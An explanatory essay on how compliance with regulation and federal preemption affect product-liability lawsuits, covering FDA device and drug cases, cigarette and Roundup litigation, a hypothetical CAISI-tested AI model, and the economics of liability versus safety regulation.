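Merrill advises judges to find out precisely what the agency required and why. That includes whether the rule was a minimum. Ausness and colleagues argue that modern regulations typically reflect the state of the art, and some surely do. Under a model statute that the Commerce Department published in 1979, compliance would create a presumption in the firm's favor only if the standard rested on thorough testing, took account of consumers' interests, reflected the technology reasonably available when the firm made the product, and was more than a minimum. Competitors' practices are useful evidence too. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's own safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, so a firm that meets an old rule while its rivals do much better has a weak defense.

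The agency must also have considered the danger that caused the injury. In the Restatement commentary's example of a product that tips over, a regulation helps the maker only if it addresses stability in a way that makes such accidents less likely. The law professor Mark Geistfeld, in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (2014), finds one principle behind several such doctrines: courts defer to a statute or regulation when it rests on a policy decision relevant to the claim before them. On that view, the Nashville case depends on why the code did not require sprinklers. A court would have good reason to respect the officials' choice if they had weighed the lives at stake against the cost of refitting older buildings. If they had never considered the matter, the code would be weak evidence of what a careful owner would have done.

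Companies can all truthfully say that the FDA regulates them even though it supervises some more closely than others. Merrill compares the agency's role in cosmetics to that of a highway patrol officer, who acts when something dangerous comes into view. When he wrote in 2004, a cosmetics maker did not have to test its products or show the agency anything before selling them. A new sweetener needed approval, which was based on animal experiments. A new drug had to be tested in people, sometimes as many as 5,000 or 10,000, and the agency prescribed its warnings.

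A court should then ask whether the firm disclosed what it knew. Under the Restatement's commentary, compliance deserves little or no weight if someone tainted the agency's process by giving it false information or withholding necessary facts. The firm should have to produce what it submitted to the agency, since the injured person usually doesn't have those documents.

The last thing to check is whether new evidence has appeared since the approval, which reflects only what the agency knew at the time. Follow-up can be poor. Between 2005 and 2011, the FDA ordered 223 studies of devices it had approved. By the time of a 2014 review, companies had completed 26%, and the agency had never penalized anyone for delay. The unfinished studies matter because 53% of the completed ones led the FDA to ask for a label change.

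The Riata, a wire that connected an implanted defibrillator to the heart, combined several of these problems. Rabin and Picard report that it had premarket approval, but that the FDA cleared the version at issue after fourteen supplements, which are applications for changes and generally need no new clinical data. Inner cables began to poke through the casing, which could cause unwanted shocks or stop the device from working in an emergency. In November 2011 the manufacturer, St. Jude Medical, said 1% of patients were affected. A study the following July found signs of failure in nearly 20%. The FDA had also found that, as of 2009, the company's reports of injuries and malfunctions left out required information. The original approval could not establish whether St. Jude had given adequate warning, because much of the relevant evidence came later. The company settled about 950 cases in 2015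 for an estimated $14.25 million.

### The "light" cigarette cases

Lawsuits against cigarette makers tested how much a long history of supervision could protect a firm when regulators had approved very little. From the late 1960s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, measured tar and nicotine with a machine that took a puff of fixed size once a minute. Companies sold brands with low readings as "light". But smokers can inhale about as much tar from these as from regular cigarettes by taking deeper puffs or covering the tiny filter holes that dilute the smoke. Several groups of smokers sued Philip Morris, alleging that it knew this and deceived them.

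An Illinois trial judge ordered Philip Morris in 2003 to pay $10.1 billion, including $3 billion in punitive damages. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed the judgment four to two in Price v. Philip Morris (2005). The state's consumer fraud act exempts conduct "specifically authorized" by laws that a state or federal regulator administers. No FTC regulation authorized the word "light", but the majority relied on two FTC settlement orders, from 1971 and 1995, that resolved complaints about tar advertising. The orders allowed claims such as "low tar" if the advertisement also disclosed the tar and nicotine figures. The majority read them as permission for the whole industry, so it did not have to decide whether Philip Morris had misled anyone.

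Philip Morris was not a party to either order. Each settled a complaint against another company and specified what that company had to stop doing. Such a settlement reflects what the agency could get from one opponent with the evidence it had. The FTC could reasonably have agreed to those terms without concluding that "light" honestly described any cigarette. The orders are weak on the questions a court should ask. They were narrow, and the majority's reading did not depend on the FTC having decided whether "light" misled smokers who inhaled more deeply.

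In Watson v. Philip Morris (2007), the company used its history with the FTC for a different purpose, to try to move a lawsuit from state to federal court. Two smokers had sued in Arkansas, alleging that Philip Morris designed its cigarettes to register less tar on the machine than smokers would inhale. The company relied on a statute that allows federal officers, and people "acting under" them, to move cases out of state court. Congress first created this protection for officials who faced hostile local judges. Two lower courts accepted the company's argument because the FTC had supervised cigarette testing in such detail.

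The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Someone acts under an officer by helping the officer carry out the government's work, and obeying the law does not count as such help, however detailed the rules or close the supervision. Otherwise a taxpayer filling in a complicated federal form would qualify. The industry had run the testing laboratory since 1987, and the company argued that the FTC had handed over the testing to it. The Court found no contract, payment or other sign that the commission had made the industry its agent. Watson decided only which court would hear the case, but its reasoning refutes the suggestion, common in regulated firms' public statements, that close supervision makes the firm and the government partners.

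In Altria Group v. Good (2008), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that had succeeded in Illinois, though it was made under a different doctrine. Smokers in Maine had sued the company, a Philip Morris business, under a state law against deceptive practices, and the company argued that the FTC's decades of involvement with tar claims preempted the suit. The Court noted that the 1971 order only prohibited conduct and in any case bound only the parties to it. The government told the Court that the FTC had no policy authorizing the terms "light" or "low tar", and the commission had withdrawn its old guidance on the testing method weeks before the decision. Four justices dissented because they thought the federal cigarette labeling law barred the claim, not because of the FTC's history.

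Altria did not overrule Price, which interpreted an exemption in an Illinois statute. The Illinois smokers tried to use Altria to revive their $10.1 billion judgment, and an appeals court reinstated it in 2014. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out that ruling on procedural grounds the next year, and the judgment was never restored. Altria is nonetheless the better guide to what a settlement order means, because the U.S. Supreme Court had the agency's own account of its policy. The result in Price depended on the wording of one state's exemption and a generous reading of it.

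### Coinbase's registration statement

Coinbase had more recent and more direct contact with its regulator. The SEC declared the company's registration statement effective before its shares began trading in April 2021. In June 2023 the agency sued, alleging that Coinbase had operated as an unregistered securities exchange, broker and clearing agency since at least 2019. The suit also covered its staking program, in which customers earn rewards for committing their assets to help run a blockchain. Coinbase protested that the SEC had reviewed the same business and let the company go public. Its registration statement had explained how it chose which assets to list and had mentioned staking 57 times.

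The SEC had seen what Coinbase did, but its staff had reviewed the filing for disclosure, and a business can fully disclose an activity that turns out to be illegal. The filing warned investors that regulators or courts might decide that some assets on the platform were securities. Courts also very rarely hold that an official's silence prevents the government from enforcing a statute.

At a hearing in July 2023, Judge Katherine Polk Failla said she would have expected the SEC to look into Coinbase's business during its review and to warn the company if it saw a problem. But in March 2024 she allowed most of the case to continue, dismissing only the claim that Coinbase acted as a broker through its Wallet app. She also rejected the company's argument that it had lacked fair notice that the securities laws might apply.

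The case ended without a court deciding who was right. In January 2025, Failla paused it so that an appeals court could consider whether the transactions were securities at all. The next month the SEC, under new leadership, dropped the suit permanently, and Coinbase paid nothing. The agency said it was acting to help reform its approach to the crypto industry and that the decision did not reflect a view of the merits. Coinbase therefore can't cite the dismissal as proof that the 2021 review had cleared its business.

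### When the government chose the design

A firm has a much better argument if the government decided what it should build. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, claiming among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000.

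In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law can displace such a claim. Choosing military equipment involves trading safety against performance in combat, and if contractors had to pay for the government's choices, they would add the cost to their prices. A contractor has a defense to a claim about the design of military equipment if:

- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
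- the equipment conformed to them; and
- the contractor warned the government about dangers in using the equipment that it knew of and the government did not.

The duty to warn is meant to stop the defense from encouraging contractors to keep quiet about dangers. A contractor that reports a danger may lose the order, and without the duty it could say nothing and still have the defense.

The need for precise specifications limits the defense to features the government cared about. The Court gave the example of an officer who orders standard helicopters by model number. If their hatches happen to open outward, nobody in the government chose that feature, and the defense does not apply. Most regulated firms are even further from the contractor's position in Boyle. A regulator that permits a product has usually left the design to the company, and its buyers are members of the public who made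 no such trade-off.

### Michigan's immunity for drug makers

In 1995 Michigan went further than any other state toward the defense that Ausness wanted. Under a law that took effect the following year, a drug was not defective or unreasonably dangerous if the FDA had approved it and the maker had complied with the approval, so the maker was immune even from claims for compensation. The protection did not apply if the maker had bribed an official, or if it had intentionally withheld or misrepresented required information and the FDA would otherwise have refused or withdrawn its approval.

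The exception for withheld information, as written, resembled the duty to warn in Boyle, but it was almost impossible to use. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that federal law preempts state lawsuits for defrauding the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job. A federal appeals court then ruled in 2004 that Michigan patients could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed in 2006, and the Supreme Court split four to four on the question in 2008, which left both rulings in place. Patients in courts that followed the 2004 ruling therefore needed a formal finding of fraud from the FDA, which had little reason to reopen its own approval for a private lawsuit.

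Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from across the country. The immunity blocked Michigan residents from suing. In 2011 a state appeals court ruled that it also barred a suit by Michigan's attorney general to recover public money spent on the drug.

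Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023, effective February 2024. The law had required honesty toward the regulator, as any AI safe harbor statute probably would, but it did not guarantee injured people a way to prove dishonesty in court.

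## Deciding whether an agency's approval bars the lawsuit

Michigan could repeal its immunity for drug makers because its legislature had created it, but no state can repeal preemption, which follows from the constitutional clause that makes federal law supreme. Preemption can end a claim even if the product was dangerous.

Express preemption applies when a federal statute explicitly bars states from imposing certain rules. Without such a clause, a firm must rely on implied preemption and show that state law conflicts with federal law, either because nobody could obey both or because the state rule would obstruct Congress's goals.

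### The test for express preemption

Congress wrote almost the same clause for medical devices and for pesticides. A state may not impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A court applying such a clause has four things to decide:

1. Does a federal statute displace state requirements for this kind of product?
2. Did the agency's action create a binding federal requirement for this particular product?
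3. Would the lawsuit, if it succeeded, require the firm to do something different or additional?
4. Does the lawsuit merely enforce a duty that federal law already imposes? If so, it survives.

A claim for damages can count as a state "requirement" even though no official orders the company to do anything. A company that has to pay damages has broken a legal duty, and the prospect of paying again gives it a reason to change the product. Justice Scalia relied on that reasoning in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), four justices had been skeptical, pointing out that Congress could have barred any "remedy" under state law if it had wanted to stop lawsuits. The other five read "requirement" more broadly, and the Court has followed their reading since.

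### Two heart devices

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the pulse to the heart. She and her husband sued the maker, Medtronic, under Florida law. Medtronic argued that the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which set up federal review of devices before sale, barred the whole suit.

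The FDA had allowed the lead onto the market in 1982 as substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. Congress had let devices from before 1976 stay on the market without premarket approval, and equivalence review let newer products compete with them. This review took the agency an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. Reviewers compared the new device with an old one whose safety the agency might never have examined, so they could clear a dangerous device because it matched an older dangerous one. The agency warned Medtronic in its letter that the finding was not an official approval.

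The Supreme Court let the Lohrs' claims proceed. The FDA's review concerned "equivalence, not safety", and the agency had not required the lead to take any particular form. Federal manufacturing and labeling rules did bind Medtronic, but they applied to almost every device, and the Court found them too general to displace Florida's law. It also held that Florida could award damages for breach of a duty that matched a federal one. Such a claim gives the manufacturer another reason to obey an existing rule without adding a new rule.

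In the second case, the Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one. Charles Riegel's doctor had used the company's balloon catheter in 1996 to widen a badly calcified artery, although the label advised against using it in such arteries. The doctor inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the label's maximum of eight, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued under New York law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, the ruling barred claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence at every stage from design to marketing, to the extent that they went beyond the federal requirements.

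The FDA had judged the catheter's safety before granting it premarket approval in 1994. Medtronic then had to make it almost exactly as its application described and needed the agency's permission for any change that would affect safety. A New York jury that found the design too weak would have required a different catheter from the one the FDA had approved.

The depth of the review distinguished the two cases only because of its legal consequences. If the FDA had spent 1,200 hours studying the catheter and then left Medtronic free to redesign it, there would have been no federal requirement for New York law to contradict. The Court also looked at the kind of review the law prescribed, without asking how well the FDA had carried it out. So an approval based on a single small study, like many of those Rabin and Picard described, protects the maker as much as one based on excellent evidence.

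Scalia defended the result partly on the ground that an expert agency can weigh benefits against dangers better than a jury. Justice Ginsburg dissented, noting that Congress passed the 1976 law after disasters such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to 16 deaths by mid-1975. Hundreds of people had already sued, and she found no sign that Congress meant to stop such suits. She thought the clause targeted states such as California that had set up their own approval systems. Justice Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because the words of the statute went further than its purpose. His account seems the most accurate. Congress probably did not foresee the clause's effect, but the text still supports the majority.

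The ruling covers few new devices because few receive premarket approval. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through equivalence review and granted premarket approval to 32, about one in a hundred. But those 32 were in the highest risk class, so the patients who lost their claims include some of those a faulty device could harm most.

### Drugs and the fully informed agency

Congress wrote no preemption clause for prescription drugs, so their makers have to prove an actual conflict between state and federal law. In April 2000, Diana Levine went to a clinic with a migraine and received Wyeth's drug Phenergan for her nausea. Injecting it directly into a vein risks catastrophic harm, and she lost an arm. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the FDA had judged the label's warnings sufficient when it approved the drug in 1955 and when it approved later changes, but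 a Vermont jury found them inadequate.

Wyeth argued that it could not obey both the jury and the FDA. The Court disagreed because an FDA rule lets a drug maker add or strengthen a warning without waiting for permission. Wyeth could have used that rule, and there was no evidence that the agency would have rejected the change. The FDA-approved label was therefore a minimum that the company could improve on. Makers of many generic drugs must copy the brand's label and cannot strengthen it alone, so in 2011 the Court held that federal law preempts some failure-to-warn claims against them.

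FDA Law Blog observed that after Wyeth, a company's defense could depend on its dealings with the agency. Ten years later, the Court specified what a company must show, in a case about fractures that patients blamed on Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax. The maker must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law demands, and that the FDA replied that it would not approve that warning, according to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* summary of the holding. A judge decides this, not a jury. Only agency action taken under authority from Congress counts, as Justia's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019) explains. Justice Thomas thought that the FDA's response letters to Merck failed that condition because they were not final actions with the force of law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Decides Prescription Drug Preemption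 Case in Favor of Drug Manufacturer*.

The two systems give firms very different incentives when they decide what to tell their regulator. A device maker's protection comes from getting an approval, while a drug maker is protected only if it gave the FDA the best case for a stronger warning and the FDA rejected it. A drug maker that withheld troubling data cannot show that the agency was fully informed, so its defense fails. The drug rule is harder on companies, but it comes closer to protecting only decisions in which an expert agency considered the danger and accepted it.

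### Suing over what the agency never saw

Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee (2001), the ruling that made Michigan's fraud exception so hard to use, closed off the most direct way for patients to answer a preemption defense by showing that the firm had deceived the agency. Patients blamed their injuries on screws that surgeons had implanted in their spines. They sued Buckman, a consultant that had helped the manufacturer get the screws through the FDA's equivalence review. The FDA had twice refused to clear the screws for use in the spine, and the patients alleged that the manufacturer and Buckman then got them through by telling the agency they were for arm and leg bones.

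The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claim. The FDA can investigate and punish companies that lie to it, and it needs discretion over when to do so. The justices also worried that applicants who feared state lawsuits would submit far more documents than the agency wanted. These are real concerns, but the ruling leaves the injured person dependent on an agency that may not know it has been misled.

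Together, Buckman and Riegel leave patients with approved devices a narrow range of claims. Patients must identify conduct that broke a federal rule, because Riegel bars claims that demand more than federal law does. They must also base the claim on a duty that state law would impose anyway, because Buckman bars claims that exist only because someone misled the FDA. A patient can sue a company for carelessly making a device with the wrong material, contrary to the approved specifications, but usually cannot sue it for hiding bad test results from the FDA. Courts disagree about cases in between, such as those over a company's failure to report injuries to the agency after approval.

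The Albrecht rule avoids some of this trouble because the drug maker raises the defense and must prove what it disclosed, so the patient does not have to accuse anyone of fraud. Neither Riegel nor the test for express preemption includes a similar disclosure requirement.

### Monsanto v. Durnell

The Court's most recent major decision on the subject concerned Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. John Durnell used Roundup for about twenty years and then developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. He sued in Missouri in January 2019, arguing that the label should have warned of cancer. In September 2023 a St. Louis jury awarded him $1.25 million for failure to warn but rejected his claims of defective design and negligence, according to a summary published by the Federalist Society.

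The Supreme Court did not resolve the long-standing scientific dispute over whether glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, causes cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first registered glyphosate in 1974. National Law Review's *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026) recounts that a 1985 review classed it as a possible human carcinogen, but the agency changed its view after another animal study, and every review since 1991 has found it unlikely to cause cancer. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union reached similar conclusions. The lawsuits followed after the World Health Organization's cancer research agency called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" in 2015.

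It decided whether Durnell could sue at all. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires the EPA to determine, before registering a pesticide, that its label contains every warning necessary to protect health and is not misleading. The manufacturer must then use that label, and may face civil or criminal penalties if it changes the label without permission. Missouri's courts had let the verdict stand because they saw no conflict. According to Hjelmaas in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, they considered the state's duty to warn "fully consistent" with FIFRA's ban on selling a "misbranded" pesticide, one whose label is misleading or lacks a necessary warning. Two federal appeals courts had taken a similar view of Roundup claims, while a third had held in 2024 that FIFRA barred them.

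On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7-2 for Monsanto in an opinion by Justice Kavanaugh. The case fits the four steps closely. FIFRA bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and both sides accepted that this covers damages claims. Monsanto had to use the label the EPA had approved, which had no cancer warning, but Durnell's claim would have required one. The majority treated Riegel as strong support because the FDA's approval of a device and the EPA's approval of a label both follow a safety review and bind the manufacturer.

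On the last step, Durnell's best argument was that his claim only mirrored federal law, because Missouri and FIFRA both require adequate warnings. Kavanaugh replied that this described the two laws at "far too high a level of generality", according to Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026). Almost any state safety claim matches federal law if both are described only as a duty to warn adequately. The majority instead compared the claim with what the EPA had decided about this label.

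Durnell also pointed to a provision that registration is no defense to an offense under FIFRA. The majority read it as applying only to offenses under the federal act, not to state lawsuits. Durnell was also concerned that a label might fall behind the science. The majority answered that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, the EPA can demand more data, and outsiders can petition the agency to change a label. Whether those procedures work quickly enough depends on the agency, and they don't compensate injured people.

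The hardest precedent for Monsanto was Bates v. Dow Agrosciences (2005), in which Texas peanut farmers said a weedkiller had damaged their crops. The Court refused to hold that FIFRA barred all of their claims, even though the EPA had approved the label. Kavanaugh distinguished the case by what the agency had reviewed. When the EPA registers a pesticide, it assesses safety but not whether the product works as advertised, so its approval of the Bates label reflected no judgment on the farmers' complaint. The Court in Bates had also said that FIFRA would bar, for example, a claim that a label should have said "danger" instead of the "caution" the EPA required.

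Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the majority had picked the wrong federal requirement. In her view, the binding rule was the ban on misbranding, which still applies after the EPA approves a label. FIFRA makes registration prima facie evidence that a label complies, which a court accepts unless someone proves otherwise. That provision would make little sense if registration were conclusive. She added that the Court in Bates had sent the farmers' case back for a comparison of state law with the misbranding standard, which would have been pointless if approval settled the matter.

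Jackson's strongest evidence involved Roundup itself. In 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not warn that the product could leak. It later found that the product could leak or spray onto users who followed the directions, and it fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide even though the company had used the approved label. *Roundup®, FIFRA, and Federal Uniformity* (Aidala, Burchi and Hansen, 2026) quotes the majority as calling enforcement against an approved label a "theoretical possibility" when new evidence has made the label outdated. The fine makes such enforcement look less theoretical. Still, the majority had the stronger practical argument. It read the law as barring Monsanto from adding a cancer warning on its own, and the EPA had announced in 2019 that it would not approve labels claiming that glyphosate is known to cause cancer. Jackson answered that a company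 can always stop selling a product it cannot label adequately, which is true but would make the EPA's permission to sell much less valuable.

### What remains after Durnell

After the decision, people can still sue pesticide companies over a product's design, a manufacturing flaw, inadequate testing or claims in advertisements. This does little for Durnell, because the jury had already rejected his design and negligence claims, but it may matter a great deal to other plaintiffs. Michael Herz, a law professor writing in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme*, counted about 65,000 pending Roundup suits in state courts and 4,000 in federal courts, after Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 for around $11 billion. Many of the suits rest on several legal theories, though failure to warn had been the most successful.

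One large open question is whether the EPA's approval of a label bars a lawsuit over a danger the agency never considered. In a June 2026 client alert, the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that parts of the opinion suggest no state may add anything to an approved label, while other parts rely heavily on the EPA's repeated study of cancer. The second, narrower reading fits better with the opinion's treatment of Bates, where approval carried no weight on a subject the agency had not reviewed.

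Such a ruling can affect how manufacturers deal with a regulator. The firm advises them to encourage the EPA to consider a hazard by giving it studies "demonstrating that the risk is low", and to keep thorough records of the agency's review. The EPA would then have more information, but a party with a lawsuit in mind would have selected it. Manufacturers must separately report evidence of harm, and the protection from lawsuits is fair only to the extent that they do.

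The law firm Dechert expects the decision to help industries beyond pesticides, because Kavanaugh cited similar clauses for over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics, food labels and meat. Herz thinks its influence is limited to pesticide labels. Dechert is right that the reasoning can apply to other products, but it can't apply equally well to everything on that list. The FDA does not approve cosmetics labels before sale, for example, so a cosmetics company would have to find some other binding federal requirement that the lawsuit contradicted.

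### An AI model that CAISI tested

Suppose a developer gives CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, early access to a model. CAISI's staff test whether the model can help someone break into computer networks and report no serious concern. After the developer releases the model, a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's records system. The hospital sues in state court, claiming that the developer was careless with its safeguards and failed to warn customers of the danger. This is about the best case a developer could have for preemption, since the government examined the risk that caused the harm.

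The defense nonetheless fails at the start because, as of early December 2026, Congress had enacted no statute that displaces state damages claims over AI models. Neither CAISI's agreements with developers nor the voluntary framework in the June 2026 executive order can substitute for such a statute.

Even if Congress had passed a clause like the one for medical devices and changed nothing else, the developer would still lose, because CAISI's test created no binding requirement. The developer did not need CAISI's permission to release the model and could alter it the next day. In Lohr, the FDA's clearance was a legal condition of selling the pacemaker lead, but it still imposed no requirement on the design. A voluntary test is even further from premarket approval than that clearance was.

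Without a federal requirement for this model, the hospital's demands for stronger safeguards or a clearer warning cannot be different from, or additional to, what federal law requires of it. The hospital therefore does not need to show that its claim mirrors a federal duty, since that showing is needed only when an agency's requirements would otherwise bar the lawsuit.

Implied preemption would not help the developer either. No federal rule stops it from adding a safeguard or a warning, so it can obey state law without breaking federal law. A letter from CAISI staff calling an extra warning unnecessary would not change this. Under Albrecht, only agency action under authority from Congress can determine whether state law is preempted, and Congress has given CAISI no authority over what developers tell their customers. The developer could also argue that lawsuits will discourage companies from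 volunteering for tests. That is a reasonable argument to make to Congress, but a court would need a federal law that conflicts with the lawsuit.

A defense based on the government's "green light" for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 would face the same objections. Officials may have had real influence over the timing of the launch, but their permission did not require OpenAI to release the model in one approved form. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June were different, because a company must obey them. If such an order had required particular safeguards and forbidden any others, a developer could plausibly argue that it could not satisfy both the order and a state jury. But an order that only restricts who may have a model contains no judgment that the model's safeguards are adequate.

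To give a developer the protection that Medtronic had in Riegel, Congress would have to enact three things:

- a clause that displaces state requirements for AI models, preferably stating that this includes damages claims;
- authority for an agency to review a model before release, judge its safety and refuse permission; and
- a duty to release the model in the form the agency approved, and to get permission for later changes that affect safety.

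Developers might not welcome the last of these. A catheter's design can stay the same for years, while a developer may change a model's training, instructions or safeguards many times. Requiring approval for each significant change could cause long delays, but without that requirement the developer would be claiming protection for a product the agency had never seen. The statute would also have to specify which risks the approval covered. Under the Court's reasoning in Bates, an approval that covered only cyberattacks would not stop a patient from suing over harmful medical advice.

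Congress could also protect developers without requiring an agency to approve their models. Its 1969 cigarette labeling law specified the health warning itself and displaced state requirements about smoking and health in the advertising of properly labeled brands, with no agency reviewing each product. A statute could likewise bar claims against any developer that let CAISI test its model, and courts would probably enforce it even if the tests had gone badly. The developer would receive the benefit of Riegel for taking part in a test, although no one had decided that the model was safe enough to sell. Bills to override state AI laws raise the same choice on a larger scale.

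Under either approach, if the statute made protection depend on honest disclosure but left enforcement entirely to the agency, a court might rely on Buckman to hold that injured people may not prove a developer withheld test results showing danger. Congress can prevent this by stating in the statute that they may prove it in court without waiting for the agency to find fraud.

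## Estimating whether legal protection makes firms less careful

Preemption or a compliance defense can block injured people's lawsuits. Whether more people then get hurt depends on how much the threat of those lawsuits made firms careful. Ausness's equation represents this effect as D, the accident costs that lawsuits prevent. In 1996 nobody knew the size of D, though economists had worked out when it should be large. Researchers have since looked for the effect in the records of medical device makers.

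### When to use regulation, lawsuits or both

The standard account comes from an economist at Harvard Law School. Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine which system controls a danger better:

- whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk;
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might cause;
- whether it would face a lawsuit at all; and
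- what each system costs to run.

Liability usually makes better use of information than regulation does. A firm tends to know better than an official how dangerous its product is and what it would cost to make it safer, and a firm that pays for its accidents has a reason to use that knowledge. But the threat of paying has little effect if the firm doesn't have the money, or if victims never find out what hurt them, cannot prove it, or have each lost too little to hire a lawyer. Regulation works better in those cases because it applies before anyone is hurt. Either system can cost less to run, since each lawsuit is expensive but courts get involved only after an accident, while a regulator has to check many firms that would never have had one.

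Shavell concluded that lawsuits should be the main way to control ordinary accident risks, and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) then showed formally why neither system alone produces the right amount of care. Regulators have imperfect information, and liability is weaker when a firm might escape a suit or be unable to pay. Either system can be better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one.

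### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a product can cause an accident that does $200 million of harm, and its maker decides how much to spend on preventing it. The expected harm is the chance of the accident multiplied by $200 million.

| Spending on care | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| $1 million | 2% | $4.0 million | $5.0 million |
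| $2 million | 1.2% | $2.4 million | $4.4 million |
| $3 million | 0.9% | $1.8 million | $4.8 million |

The total of care spending and expected harm is lowest when the firm spends $2 million on care, because a third million would prevent only $600,000 of expected harm. A firm that had to pay for every accident would face these same totals, so it would choose $2 million without a regulator requiring it.

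Now suppose a regulator requires $1 million of care and the law makes compliance a complete defense. The firm spends $1 million and stops, because spending more would not reduce its liability. The total expected cost is $5 million, $600,000 more than the minimum. The firm's expected cost falls from $4.4 million to $1 million, and the victims bear the remaining $4 million.

A partial defense can have the same effect. Suppose the firm expects to pay for only half the harm, perhaps because some juries accept compliance as a defense or because half the victims never sue. Its total expected cost is then $3 million if it spends $1 million on care and $3.2 million if it spends $2 million, so it again spends only $1 million.

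Both results depend on the regulator requiring too little care. If the rule had required $2 million, a complete defense would not have changed the firm's spending. The damage from a compliance defense therefore depends on how far the required care falls short of the care worth taking, and on whether lawsuits would have closed that gap.

Lawsuits alone would not make some firms spend money on care. A firm with the same product but only $40 million to lose has a 4% chance of losing that amount if it spends nothing on care, an expected loss of $1.6 million. Spending $1 million would halve the expected loss but raise the firm's total cost to $1.8 million, so under liability alone it spends nothing and leaves the public with $8 million of expected harm. A regulatory minimum of $1 million would reduce the combined cost of care and expected harm to $5 million, a much larger gain than lawsuits could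 achieve at this firm. With these numbers, liability makes a firm spend the first million only if it has more than $50 million at stake, and the second only if it has more than $125 million.

A compliance defense therefore does little to change the behavior of a firm with few assets, because lawsuits already had little influence on it. Moral hazard from legal protection is mainly a problem with firms that have substantial assets.

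### When nobody knows what a court will require

The example assumes that the firm pays whenever its product causes the accident. In a negligence case, it pays only if a court finds it careless, and it may have to choose its precautions without knowing how much care the court will require. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that this uncertainty makes negligence law inefficient when used alone, and that a safety standard set in advance can correct the problem. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

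Uncertainty about how a court will rule can lead the same illustrative firm to spend too little or too much on precautions. Suppose it would certainly lose in court if it spent nothing, and expects a 40% chance of losing if it spends $1 million, 30% if it spends $2 million and 20% if it spends $3 million. Counting the precautions, its expected cost is $2.6 million if it spends $1 million and $2.72 million if it spends $2 million, so it stops at $1 million, which is too little. If it instead expects an 80% chance of losing after spending $1 million, 50% after $2 million and none after $3 million, it will spend $3 million, although the last million costs more than it saves.

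Kolstad and colleagues also concluded that a regulator should set a lower standard when lawsuits are available than when the standard is the only incentive for care. Suppose the example includes a second firm whose product has the same chances of an accident, but whose accident would do only $60 million of harm, so it should spend $1 million on care. If the regulator can't tell the two firms apart and there are no lawsuits, its best single rule is to require each to spend $2 million, for a combined expected cost of $7.12 million. With full liability and enough money to pay damages, each firm will choose its own best level of care, and the combined cost falls to $6.6 million. The regulator can then lower the requirement to $1 million and keep it as a safeguard against firms that could not pay.

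A regulator that follows the advice knowingly sets a standard that is too low for the more dangerous firms and relies on lawsuits to make them take more care. If a legislature then makes compliance a complete defense, those firms take only the care the standard requires, which the regulator knew was too little. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci observe in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* that courts tend to demand more than regulators.

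Mistakes by courts are a better argument for some protection. If juries often blame firms that were careful, some of them will give up a useful product rather than spend more on safety. A court that gives weight to compliance with a well-informed rule will make fewer of these mistakes. That is a reason to reduce what a compliant firm pays, but it doesn't follow that the firm should pay nothing.

### Three studies of medical devices

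The models predict the direction of the effect but not its size. To estimate the size, researchers have used two kinds of legal change. In 2008, Riegel v. Medtronic barred most state claims over devices with premarket approval. Over several decades, the FDA also moved many types of device into less regulated classes. Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, generally need premarket approval. Class II devices usually go through the lighter equivalence review, and most Class I devices need no review before sale.

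*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) and *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examine what happened around the time of the *Riegel* decision. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines changes in device class.

| Study | Products and firms | Comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
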